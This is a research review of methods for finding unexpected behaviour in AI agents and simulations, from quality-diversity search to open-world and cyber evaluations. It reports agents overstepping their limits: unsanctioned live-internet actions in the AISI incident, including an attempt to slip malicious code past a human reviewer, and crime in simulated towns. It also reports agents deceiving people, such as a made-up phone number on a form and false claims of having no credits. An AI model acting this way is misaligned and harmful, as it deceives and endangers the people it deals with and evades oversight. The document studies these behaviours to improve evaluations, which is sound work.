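Amorphous Fortress is a small artificial-life simulation in which the software evolves the inhabitants along with their world. Each type of inhabitant follows a flow chart whose nodes are actions, such as moving at random, chasing or removing another type, or copying itself, and whose links are conditions, such as being next to a particular type. Charity and colleagues, who built it, wanted to find worlds where unexpected events are likely. They used a hill-climber, which changes one world at random and keeps the new version if it is better. They suggested trying novelty search or MAP-Elites next.

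Earle, Charity and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity in the Amorphous Fortress (QD-AF)*, took up the second suggestion. Their grid had two features: the average number of inhabitants left at the end, from 0 to 156, and the total number of nodes in the flow charts of all 15 types, from 15 to 1,410. Quality was the proportion of nodes and links that the inhabitants actually used,

f = e / t,

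where e is the number used at least once and t is the total. A world with 200 nodes and links, of which 50 come into play, scores 0.25. This measure penalises flow charts full of instructions that do nothing. The program ran each world for 100 steps with five random starts and continued for 10,000 generations.

The search filled nearly every cell of the grid. In worlds at the edges, the inhabitants died out or multiplied until the simulation had to stop. Some worlds nearer the middle kept a balance, with certain types growing suddenly and then dying off while others spread slowly. Neither team ran novelty search, though it could have used the same two features to describe each world. It would then have counted a world with 80 survivors as new if the earlier ones had all ended near 0 or 156.

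Quality was generally low, especially for the larger flow charts, much of which went unused. Earle and colleagues suspect that 100 steps were too few, and their overall results were still improving when the search ended. The bigger limitation for evaluators is that the researchers put no learning agent in these worlds. The experiment shows that software can produce a wide range of small ecosystems without a person designing each one. The researchers left for later the question of whether those ecosystems would bring out surprising behaviour in an agent under test.

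### Searching for behaviours

The searches described so far change the environment. In his University of Maryland doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry (2023) keeps the environment fixed and asks how many different good ways of behaving it allows.

The thesis defines the search formally. Each of n agents has a policy, a neural network that turns what the agent observes into an action. Let ξ stand for one complete set of n policies and Ξ for all possible sets. A function L gives each set a score, and m is a threshold. The search repeatedly samples sets from the regions where

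E[L(ξ)] > m,

meaning that their average score is above the threshold, checks that they really do perform that well, and looks at what the agents are doing. Terry calls behaviours above the threshold "mature". Without it, nearly everything in Ξ would be random twitching.

Nobody can sample Ξ directly, so Terry approximated it by training agents repeatedly with different hyperparameters, the settings of the learning algorithm. For most of the systems, a program tried 150 to 400 combinations of settings and kept the best 16. Terry then trained agents ten times with each of these, recorded five videos of every group that passed the threshold, and sorted the videos by hand.

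In one of the games, Knights Archers Zombies, two knights with swords and two archers defend themselves against zombies walking down the screen. Usually, either the archers dominated while the knights stood swinging at nothing, or the knights rushed to the top edge and died early. In one training run, however, the archers stood where each one's arrows protected the other. This closed off part of the map completely, and the knights hid there. This "arrow corridor" appears once among 72 recorded behaviours. If that is close to its true frequency, a researcher who trained the agents ten times would have only a 13 per cent chance of seeing it.

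The search also found previously unknown bugs in most of the environments, which their authors had to help fix. Repeating the training with a single combination of settings was a poor substitute for the full search. In the environments with more than two behaviours, only one combination, in one environment, produced them all. Terry argues that this casts doubt on studies such as the AI Economist, which used one combination of settings to look for good tax policies in a simulated economy, because the simulated citizens might have behaved differently under other settings.

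According to the abstract, the method found over a hundred behaviours in 12 systems, most of them previously unknown to the environments' creators, but the counts in the results table add up to 86. The 12 systems are eight environments and four variants, and 63 of the 86 behaviours come from four versions of Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons rolls a ball across the screen. Many of these behaviours have the same name in several versions. "Ramp", "wave", "tapping" and "crowdsurfing" occur in all four, and "ramp then wave" is counted separately from "ramp" and "wave". If each Pistonball name is counted once, the game has about 35 behaviours and the overall total is fewer than 60.

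The thesis describes as anecdotal its claim that most of the strategies were unknown to the authors. A list of the strategies they expected, dated before the search, would have settled the question and would have been easy to write for a game as simple as Pistonball. The method still found plenty of variety that ordinary training would have missed, though how much depends on how one person distinguished a ramp from a wave.

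### Language models that propose the tests

In a physical simulation, a program can vary a world by moving blocks. Tasks for language models have no parameters that simple to vary, so researchers ask a language model to invent the tasks. In Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), Lu and colleagues call the model that invents tasks the "scientist" and the model it tests the "subject". The two may be the same model.

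The scientist receives a random selection of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as a Python program, including instructions and a scorer. It checks its work and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject. A second program finds the most similar earlier tasks, and the scientist decides whether the new one is "interestingly new" compared with them. If it is, the subject attempts it several times, and the result goes into the archive as a capability or a failure. This resembles novelty search, but a language model's judgement replaces the distance score.

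With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 broad groups, at about 10 cents a task. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed a task that required three sums in a row. Asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog". At the end, around a fifth of proposals still counted as interestingly new.

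Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results. These reviewers considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether the subject's answers were correct, and the automated scorer's marks matched their judgements fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that really were correct with the share of correct answers that were marked correct. A perfect scorer gets 1.) The scorer marked slightly too many answers correct, and agreement dropped on tasks that people found very difficult.

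One of the showcase successes suggests that a search for surprising results will also tend to collect scoring mistakes, because a wrongly marked answer looks just like an unexpected ability. The task was to describe a solid from its front, side and top views. The front view is a square, 4 units on each side, with a triangle 3 units high on top. The side view is 5 units tall including the triangle. Taken literally, the solid is 7 units tall from the front and 5 from the side, so it can't exist. GPT-4o's answer, a square pyramid, passed as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

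Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used language models to generate 154 sets of questions, and crowdworkers agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the labels. More recent systems write whole situations for an agent, with a role, tools and simulated users. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and Sheshadri, 2025), a widely used open-source tool, starts from a description of a behaviour and generates varied scenarios meant to bring it out. It can therefore find situations that nobody expected, but somebody has to name the behaviour first. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models by combining Bloom's scenarios with hand-written ones and with exploratory probing by another tool, Petri. People reviewed every machine-written scenario before it was included.

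*Implicit Intelligence* (February 2026) comes closest to a search for regret. One model writes a scenario and another attempts it. If the attempt succeeds, the writer studies the record and adds complications, such as a deadline or a required order of steps, until an attempt fails. The researchers keep a scenario only if at least one leading model scores 70 per cent or less and at least one scores 100 per cent. This guarantees a gap of at least 30 points between two models, much like the gap between PAIRED's antagonist and protagonist. Like PAIRED, the method misses scenarios with a solution that no current model has found, because it discards any scenario that every model fails.

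### How good the generated scenarios are

The validation figures for the 2026 systems measure different things, so they are easy to misread. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generated 960 scenarios about risky behaviour, and two annotators checked 160 of them for realism, correct labels and well-designed tools. They reached the same pass-or-fail decision on 147, or 91.9 per cent. This figure measures agreement between the annotators, which can be high whatever the quality of the scenarios. Two annotators who each passed 95 per cent of scenarios at random would agree 90.5 per cent of the time.

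*CuBEs* (2026) compared the models that write scenarios. In 40 comparisons for each model, people preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's scenarios 80 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Flash's 72.5 per cent and DeepSeek V3's 50 per cent. The choice of model clearly matters, though 40 comparisons each are too few to separate the top two.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) gives no single figure but has the most thorough procedure. Scripts check the structure of each scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks whether it makes sense. Three commercial agents then attempt it, and human annotators read the records. When the annotators rejected a scenario, the researchers rewrote the instructions for generating scenarios instead of patching that one case. They went through this cycle three times.

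A generated scenario can also fail by giving away what it is testing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) requires the model that sets up the situation to make an action possible without telling the agent to take it or hinting that it should, and deducts marks if the model breaks this rule. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which tests emotional support, uses two judge models to reject scenarios that steer the agent towards particular advice. An agent that follows a hint shows only that it can do so, so these checks are probably more important than general realism for studying unanticipated behaviour.

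### Where the designer's expectations come back in

All these searches are meant to find things a designer would not have thought of, yet each depends on somebody's idea of what is worth finding. Mouret and Clune acknowledge this when they describe MAP-Elites as searching a "user-defined feature space". That idea can affect whether a search finds, for example, an agent that presses itself into a corner and gets thrown through the wall by the physics engine.

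A novelty search that describes each run by the agent's final position would miss an agent passing through a wall, because an agent that climbs over the wall ends up in the same place. Describing runs by the greatest height reached would distinguish the two, but the designer would have to choose height without knowing that any agent would pass through a wall. A search based on regret doesn't need such a description, and would flag the room if the antagonist had found the trick and the protagonist hadn't. Once both agents know the trick, regret falls to zero and the room drops out of the search. Terry would have seen the trick on video straight away, as long as the agents scored above the threshold, but this method requires someone to watch the videos.

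Terry suggests automating the classification with a network like the one in DIAYN, the algorithm that ended up with still poses on the DeepMind version of the one-legged robot. This would replace one person's bias with a bias toward whatever the network can easily distinguish.

Judge models have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. In ACD, repeated searches with different random starts ended with similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method produces a stable picture of the subject. It could equally reflect a consistent bias in the scientist model, which proposed and filtered the tasks each time. The human survey can't distinguish these explanations because it covered only tasks that had passed the filter. Nearly three quarters of the 5,000 rounds added nothing to the archive, and reviewing a sample of those rejected proposals would show whether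 the filter discarded good tasks.

*CuBEs* has a similar overlap. Gemini 3 Flash judged how well different models drew out the target behaviours, and the researchers then chose Gemini 3 Flash to draw them out, partly because it was cheap. Its score may be fair, but a judge from another company would have made the choice more convincing. Changing the model that writes the scenarios is not enough either. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* used two different models to write its scenarios, but people wrote all the criteria for judging the answers. In *GuardianAgentBench*, annotators check that the reference solution is the best way to do the task. This is sensible for a safety benchmark, but an open search was supposed to work without an intended solution.

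Amorphous Fortress offers a partial remedy that takes little extra work. After their search had finished, Earle and colleagues measured how much the flow charts within each world varied in size, which the search had not considered. The world with the greatest variation had the best-balanced population. An evaluator can do the same with any archive by measuring the stored runs in ways the search never used and looking at the extremes. This won't recover anything the search discarded, so it works best when the program also keeps its rejects.

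## Environments for language-model agents

Language-model agents work with files, browsers, accounts and people instead of boxes and ramps, but they can reach unforeseen solutions in a similar way. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to publish a notice on a club's website and expects it to fill in the site's form. The agent's computer also holds an old script that contains the web server's password. An agent that can read files and run commands could use the password to put the notice on the server directly, without the form. This solution depends on two rules unrelated to notices, one about who can read the script and one about which password the server accepts.

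| In the room with the wall | On a computer |
|---|---|
| Box, ramp | Files, web pages, accounts |
| Walking, pushing | Running commands, clicking, sending messages |
| Gravity, friction, solid walls | Permissions, passwords, network limits |
| An opponent | Other agents, customers, strangers online |

The comparison has limits. A command line is far more general than a push, because an agent can use it to write and run new programs. A language-model agent's actions can also be harder to undo, since a designer can put the box back after every run but can't take back an email that a stranger has read.

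### What determines the available solutions

An agent's tools determine which actions it can take. An agent that can only search a database has few ways to behave unexpectedly, while an agent with a browser can use any website that doesn't block it.

Permissions and instructions both restrict what an agent does with its tools, but only permissions make an action impossible. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated towns that use both. The software rejects any vote cast outside the town hall, whatever the agent writes. Stealing is illegal under the instructions, but the software still lets an agent take another's credits.

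Instructions can also make an unforeseen solution more likely by mentioning an option the agent would have overlooked or by suggesting that only the result matters. The Vending-Bench instructions, for example, suggested that only the bank balance mattered.

Budget and duration limit how many steps a solution can have. The budget includes money and the amount of text a model can generate while it reasons. An agent with ten minutes of internet access can look something up, while one with three days can also open an account, write to somebody and act on the reply. A designer who grants internet access for a short task should therefore reconsider it before reusing the same settings for a long one.

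### Planted solutions that agents ignored

An environment can contain an easy solution that agents rarely use. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this on three benchmarks by placing a complete solution to each task in its environment. They put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder in Terminal-Bench and in SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. In AppWorld, where agents manage email, notes and calendars in simulated apps, the researchers added a command that displays the solution and described the command in the help text.

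The researchers counted a solution as found if it appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as used if the agent then did anything with it, even just opening the file. The table gives the percentage of runs for three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks that gpt-oss-120b passed.

| Benchmark | Found | Used | Passed, original | Passed, with solution |
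|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98 | 6–17 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| AppWorld | over 90 | at most 6.3 | 40.5 | 43.1 |

In 97.5 per cent of AppWorld runs, gpt-oss-120b saw help text stating that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it ran the command in 0.5 per cent of runs.

An evaluator who runs each task once can easily miss such behaviour. If an agent uses the solution in c of n runs, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one use is

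1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If an agent uses the solution in two of ten runs, the chance of seeing this behaviour at least once is 20 per cent in one run and 53 per cent in three. Engländer and colleagues averaged this chance over all the tasks in a benchmark. On AppWorld, the Command A model's average chance of using the solution was 6.3 per cent in one run and 41.5 per cent in ten.

Several settings affected how often agents used the solutions they found. Giving agents a dedicated file editor as well as the command line raised their pass rates but made them less likely to use a solution once they had found it. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that an agent with an editor starts editing straight away instead of examining its surroundings. Adding tools can therefore make more solutions possible while leading agents to try fewer of them.

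On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 11 per cent of runs with a low reasoning budget and 37 per cent with a high one. Agents also found the solution more often with the high budget, but this doesn't explain the whole increase, because the share of found solutions that they used rose from 18 to 46 per cent. On AppWorld, usage stayed near zero at every budget. Telling agents to investigate every file before continuing gave the highest usage on Terminal-Bench, but even with the best combination of settings, they ignored the solution in most runs.

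Engländer and colleagues also compared two versions of Command A, one trained on AppWorld's practice tasks and the other on a broader set of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version passed more tasks at the first attempt (44.2 per cent against 34.5) but fewer within ten attempts (65.8 against 69.0). It also used the planted solutions less. Agents trained on a benchmark's own practice tasks may therefore be poorly suited to finding unusual solutions to it.

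An agent opens the file more often when it has no editor or when it has more time to think. Reluctance to cheat would not explain this, and inattention fits better. Still, the counts can't rule out that the agents noticed the solutions but avoided them because using them seemed like cheating. The models are also well behind the strongest of 2026, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

### Open-world evaluations

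Designers can plant files for an agent to find, but the live internet also gives it opportunities that no designer arranged. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should supplement benchmarks with long, messy, real-world tasks. Benchmarks can overstate an agent's capability because developers can train for any task that is precise enough to score automatically. They can also understate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a website's test for bots.

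The researchers use five dimensions to distinguish open-world evaluations from benchmarks.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, sealed off from the outside world | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many dependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
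| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People can help with obstacles unrelated to the capability |
| Method of evaluation | One overall score from many runs | Close reading of what the agent did |

No single dimension determines whether Kapoor and colleagues include a project. They include Anthropic's experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, even though it took place in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people examined in detail. They exclude Anthropic's use of agents to find security faults in the Firefox browser because, although the software was real, the main aim was to fix it rather than to learn about the agents.

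This realism makes results hard to compare. Websites change and more information appears online, so the same task may be easier or harder a year later, and an agent may even find a published solution to it. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did by itself. Published projects have cost anything from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, and few teams can afford enough runs to tell whether one model is better than another or just got lucky.

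Kapoor and colleagues recommend open-world evaluations for finding out what an agent can do, while accepting that they can't cleanly rank models. These evaluations also suit the study of unanticipated behaviour, because one well-documented run is enough to show that something is possible.

### Publishing an iPhone app

In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were mainly interested in the publishing process, which involved security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms and Apple's review.

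The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer and a browser for days at a time. It had a virtual Mac with administrator rights, as well as Apple, GitHub and Gmail accounts. The set-up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The researchers ran two rehearsals, stopping each before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and fixed several faults that the rehearsals revealed.

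In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times, four of them for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Apple blocks simulated clicks on its two-factor login prompts, the public release needed a person's approval, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth time, the agent couldn't find login details the researchers had given it earlier. After asking for help, it found a key for Apple's developer service in a hidden folder and used it to check on the app without logging in. This resembles the shortcut with the club's password, except that here the agent had permission to use the key.

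Apple also asked for a phone number on its form. The agent made one up, choosing a number reserved for fictional use, although it could have asked for help, as it had with the login details. Apple approved the app anyway. A test that checked only whether the app was in the store would have missed the invented number.

The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, handed these checks to subagents (helper agents it started itself) and began keeping shorter daily notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days, to $3 an hour.

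This saving depended on the environment. OpenClaw let the agent start subagents, the budget was large enough for it to continue while it was still wasteful, and the wait was long enough to make a change worthwhile. The original arrangement was also easy to improve. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that changes to the software around the model could have cut the total cost by a factor of ten.

The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its store screenshot has visible formatting errors. The experiment shows that an agent could get an app through Apple's process with little help, but a single trial is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. An agent that succeeds in only 20 per cent of runs could have produced the same result.

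### Whether to tell the agent about the test

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was in an evaluation. This could distort the result, because a model may act differently when it knows someone is observing it.

The researchers' main practical reason for telling the agent that it was being tested was that hiding this is becoming unrealistic. Capable models often recognise tests from small cues, and future agents may come across published descriptions of these experiments while doing other work. Telling the agent also let the researchers explain that they would count avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as bot-detection checks. Without this explanation, the agent might have avoided asking for help it was entitled to, and so have appeared less capable.

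They also argue that a model's awareness of being tested matters much less when evaluating capability than when evaluating alignment, which concerns how the model chooses to behave. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

This is a good argument for the researchers' question, but the invented phone number is evidence of a propensity. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged the agent to minimise visible requests for help, even if that meant making up data. One run isn't enough to tell whether the agent would also invent a number for a customer. Repeating the experiment without mentioning an evaluation would be a useful comparison, although the agent might guess that it was being evaluated.

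A model that is aware it is being tested might be more careful because it expects someone to check its work, or less careful because it thinks the people it is dealing with are imaginary. An evaluator therefore can't correct for this awareness by assuming that the model would always behave worse outside the test.

### Crime in a simulated town

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, published in September 2026, reports on agents that went on crime sprees in a virtual world. The primary paper, by Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence, describes five copies of a town with more than 40 locations. Ten agents lived in each copy for up to 15 days, with more than 120 tools, persistent memories, and live news and weather.

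In each of four towns, all ten agents used the same model. The fifth town mixed the four models. Each agent started with three credits, could earn more by winning votes for its achievements, and had to spend credits to recharge its energy. If its energy reached zero, it died.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | more than 600 |
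| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 |

The survival figures and crime counts for the Claude and mixed towns come from the paper. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* gives 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts for the Gemini town. Fortune (2026) reports that Grok committed 183 crimes and its town died out within four days. According to Gizmodo, the GPT-5-mini agents all died within a week because they failed to do what they needed to survive. Their low crime count is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour.

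Some of the unexpected behaviour was harmless or constructive. In the mixed town, a Claude agent built a five-column brick monument to agents that had died. It also published a statistical analysis of aggression in the town, with four predictions to check later. The survivors there approved the creation of a new agent called Lux and published a letter welcoming it, but Lux never appeared. Agents could propose new tools and write the code for them, but the five towns together produced only two, and agents used one six times and the other three times.

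One good reason not to read the crime figures as predictions of real-world conduct is that the environment strongly suggested crime. The prompt told agents that they would die at zero energy. It listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, then added that violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool told an agent to use it only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One agent's role was to manufacture conflict, and the suggested methods included physical confrontation. Another agent's role was to gather secrets and "take what you can".

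Akkil and colleagues deliberately included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. But an agent that burns down a building after such a prompt may be playing a character in a story, and an office assistant would not have that role or a tool for arson.

Every town had the same roles, so the roles alone don't explain the differences between towns. In the mixed town, the agent whose role was to manufacture conflict committed only three of the 237 offences, while two other agents, both using Gemini, committed 216. The differences between towns are therefore better evidence than the totals.

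Even those differences rest on few independent observations. The ten agents in a town react to each other, so one punch can set off a long series of reprisals, as happened in the Grok town, where the first agent punched hit back at once. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that the general pattern held, but they publish figures for only one representative run of each and make no statistical claims about which model is better. They also chose inexpensive models instead of each company's best, so the results may not apply to more capable ones.

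According to Live Science, the researchers attribute the crimes to the ample time agents had to develop distinct personalities. That explanation fits poorly with the researchers' own logs for Grok's town, where fighting began within hours and five agents had committed offences by the end of the first day.

The study's claim that neighbours influence an agent's behaviour is more interesting but also uncertain. A Claude agent called Kade committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, after which Kade threatened it once and stole from it twice. Grok agents, by contrast, offended less often in the mixed town, in 0.4 per cent of their actions compared with 4.6 per cent among other Grok agents. But the mixed town's three Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles, so the change could partly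 reflect their roles.

The figure of zero crimes for Claude also depends on what counts as a crime. Agents in the Claude town repeatedly told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when records showed they did have credits. The researchers confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town, though these came from only a few episodes. It isn't clear whether the messages broke a rule, because the paper lists deception as prohibited in one place and describes it elsewhere as breaking no explicit rule. The prohibitions it reproduces from the prompts and tool descriptions cover only violence, theft and arson.

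Emergence has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Verdict explains that the company builds agents for businesses, and that its chief executive used the results to argue for an extra safety layer based on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software obeys certain rules. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want another team to repeat the study with less suggestive prompts.

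### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation

In July 2026, agents in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took unsanctioned and potentially harmful actions directed at real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of the 122 runs, which covered seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

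| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and to deceive the human reviewer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

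AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. They did not escape from their sandbox, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes. AISI had switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capability. It did not tell the agents to limit their internet use or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models that developers had already trained to behave well.

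AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed the challenge had no solution within the intended limits. An agent that believes this has to give up or exceed those limits. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

Mythos 5 behaved this way in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), but this is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. The designer of a physics simulation can reset the whole world between runs, but here only the sandbox could be reset, not the internet.

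Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The term fits an agent that pursues its assigned goal by means nobody asked for, but it doesn't cover what the agent believed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test. If it thought the reviewer was fictional, the case is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person, though the reviewer still needed the same protection.

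These agents were much more enterprising than the ones that ignored a file containing the answer. The models, tasks and settings all differed, so it is unclear which of them explains the contrast. But a designer can't assume agents will overlook an opportunity because earlier ones did. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

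### Scope, network limits and live monitoring

A designer can state the scope of a task without prescribing a solution. In a cyber challenge, for example, the designer might tell the agent that it can attack only the machines on the simulated network, can use the internet only to download software, and must not post anything or contact anyone.

Stating the scope of permitted actions in an agent's instructions makes the results easier to interpret. If the instructions limit whom the agent may contact and it contacts a stranger anyway, it has either ignored or misunderstood them. Without such a limit, it may have guessed wrongly about what was acceptable.

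The designer should also check that the task can be solved within the scope, as AISI now plans to do. It would be sensible to let the agent report that a task seems impossible, as the agent in the iPhone experiment could ask for help. Otherwise, a mistake in the set-up can pressure the agent to break the rules.

The arsons in the simulated towns show that instructions alone are not enough. Network limits can block an action whatever the agent decides. If agents need the internet only to get software, the designer can install that software beforehand or allow connections only to approved download sites. AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber tests. It will also require a reason for granting internet access instead of allowing it by default.

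Blocking the internet prevents the evaluator from seeing what an agent would do with it. One compromise is to build a copy of the outside world, with imitation websites and simulated people. An agent could then try to deceive a simulated reviewer without harming anyone. But a capable agent may notice the imitation, so the evaluator is again uncertain about what it believed. This matters little for questions about capability, so a closed copy will often be good enough for those.

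If a task needs the live internet, the designer can require a person's approval before any step that is hard to undo. In the iPhone experiment, the agent could prepare the app and submit it for review, but a person had to approve its public release.

Evaluators need to monitor agents during the run. AISI's unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but its general security monitoring did not issue an alert until 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour, so earlier detection could have prevented much of the activity. In the iPhone experiment, the researchers checked on the agent daily but noticed the invented phone number only when they reviewed the logs later. They recommend having a second agent monitor the first and flag anything unusual as it happens. They also cite AI Village, a project in which agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

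An alert may come too late for actions such as sending email, so the monitor should be able to hold the message until someone has looked at it. A clear scope makes this easier, because the monitor can check for any outgoing message or new account without predicting the agent's goal.

Between runs, the designer should also check for anything the last agent left outside the sandbox. Otherwise, a later agent may build on it, and the evaluator may mistake their combined work for that of a single agent. After the July runs, AISI had to work with GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project, to remove what its agents had left there.

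## How evaluators notice and explain behaviour they did not expect

A live monitor can hold back an email or block a new account because somebody listed those actions in advance. Other measurements are limited in the same way, because the designer has to decide what to count before knowing what the agents will do. The agents' behaviour can then change completely without affecting the chosen number.

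### What the hide-and-seek statistics showed

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the reward was a poor guide to progress. One team's gain at each time step was the other's loss, so if hiders and seekers improved equally, the reward stayed the same, as it would if neither had learned anything. Baker and colleagues point out that rating systems such as Elo, used in chess, are more reliable because they compare agents with earlier versions. But a higher rating doesn't show whether agents have found a new strategy or become better at an old one.

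The researchers therefore also measured how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, in the preparation phase and over the whole game.

| New strategy | Change in the statistics |
|---|---|
| Fort building | Hiders move and lock boxes much more during preparation |
| Ramp use | Ramps move more during the main game |
| Box surfing | Boxes move slightly more during the main game |
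| Surf defence | Hiders lock more boxes during preparation |

The box-movement figures make sense to someone who has watched the hide-and-seek agents, but it would be hard to infer the agents' behaviour from the figures alone. Box surfing, which the researchers hadn't expected, caused only a slight rise in box movement. Seekers dragging loose boxes or hiders carrying them as shields could have caused the same rise. The measure also ignored direction, so a box moving towards a fort counted the same as one moving away.

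### Five tests of transferable skills

Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents' skills carried over to other tasks in the same simulated world. They compared agents trained in hide-and-seek with agents rewarded for exploring and agents with no earlier training.

| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and predict how many went left and right | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
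| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as untrained agents, but slightly slower to learn |

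The shelter result is odd because the hiders had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. A researcher with only this test might have concluded that the agents had learned nothing about construction from hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily, and that the better results came from reusing what the agents had learned to perceive. The differences were small, and most of the tests used only three training runs per method.

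The researchers also gave the tests to agents from each stage of the arms race. Memory, as measured by the navigation tasks, improved with training, but the ability to manipulate objects was unrelated to the stage. These tests can help measure an ability that somebody has already named, but they would not have led anyone to discover box surfing.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

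Evaluators can't notice a behaviour that never occurs during the test. If it occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Probability per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

If a rare behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, an evaluator needs about 3/p runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Conversely, if a behaviour does not appear in 300 runs, the evaluator can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 1 per cent.

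This assumes that someone notices every occurrence. If the reviewer or software catches only a fraction r of them (its recall), the formula becomes 1 − (1 − rp)^n. With a recall of 50 per cent, the chance of catching a 1 per cent behaviour falls to 39 per cent in 100 runs and 78 per cent in 300. It takes about 600 runs to get back to 95 per cent, so doubling recall improves the chance about as much as doubling the number of runs.

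More runs don't help with a behaviour that the environment makes impossible. They also help less when runs influence each other, as in the AISI cyber evaluation, where agents left accounts for later agents to find.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

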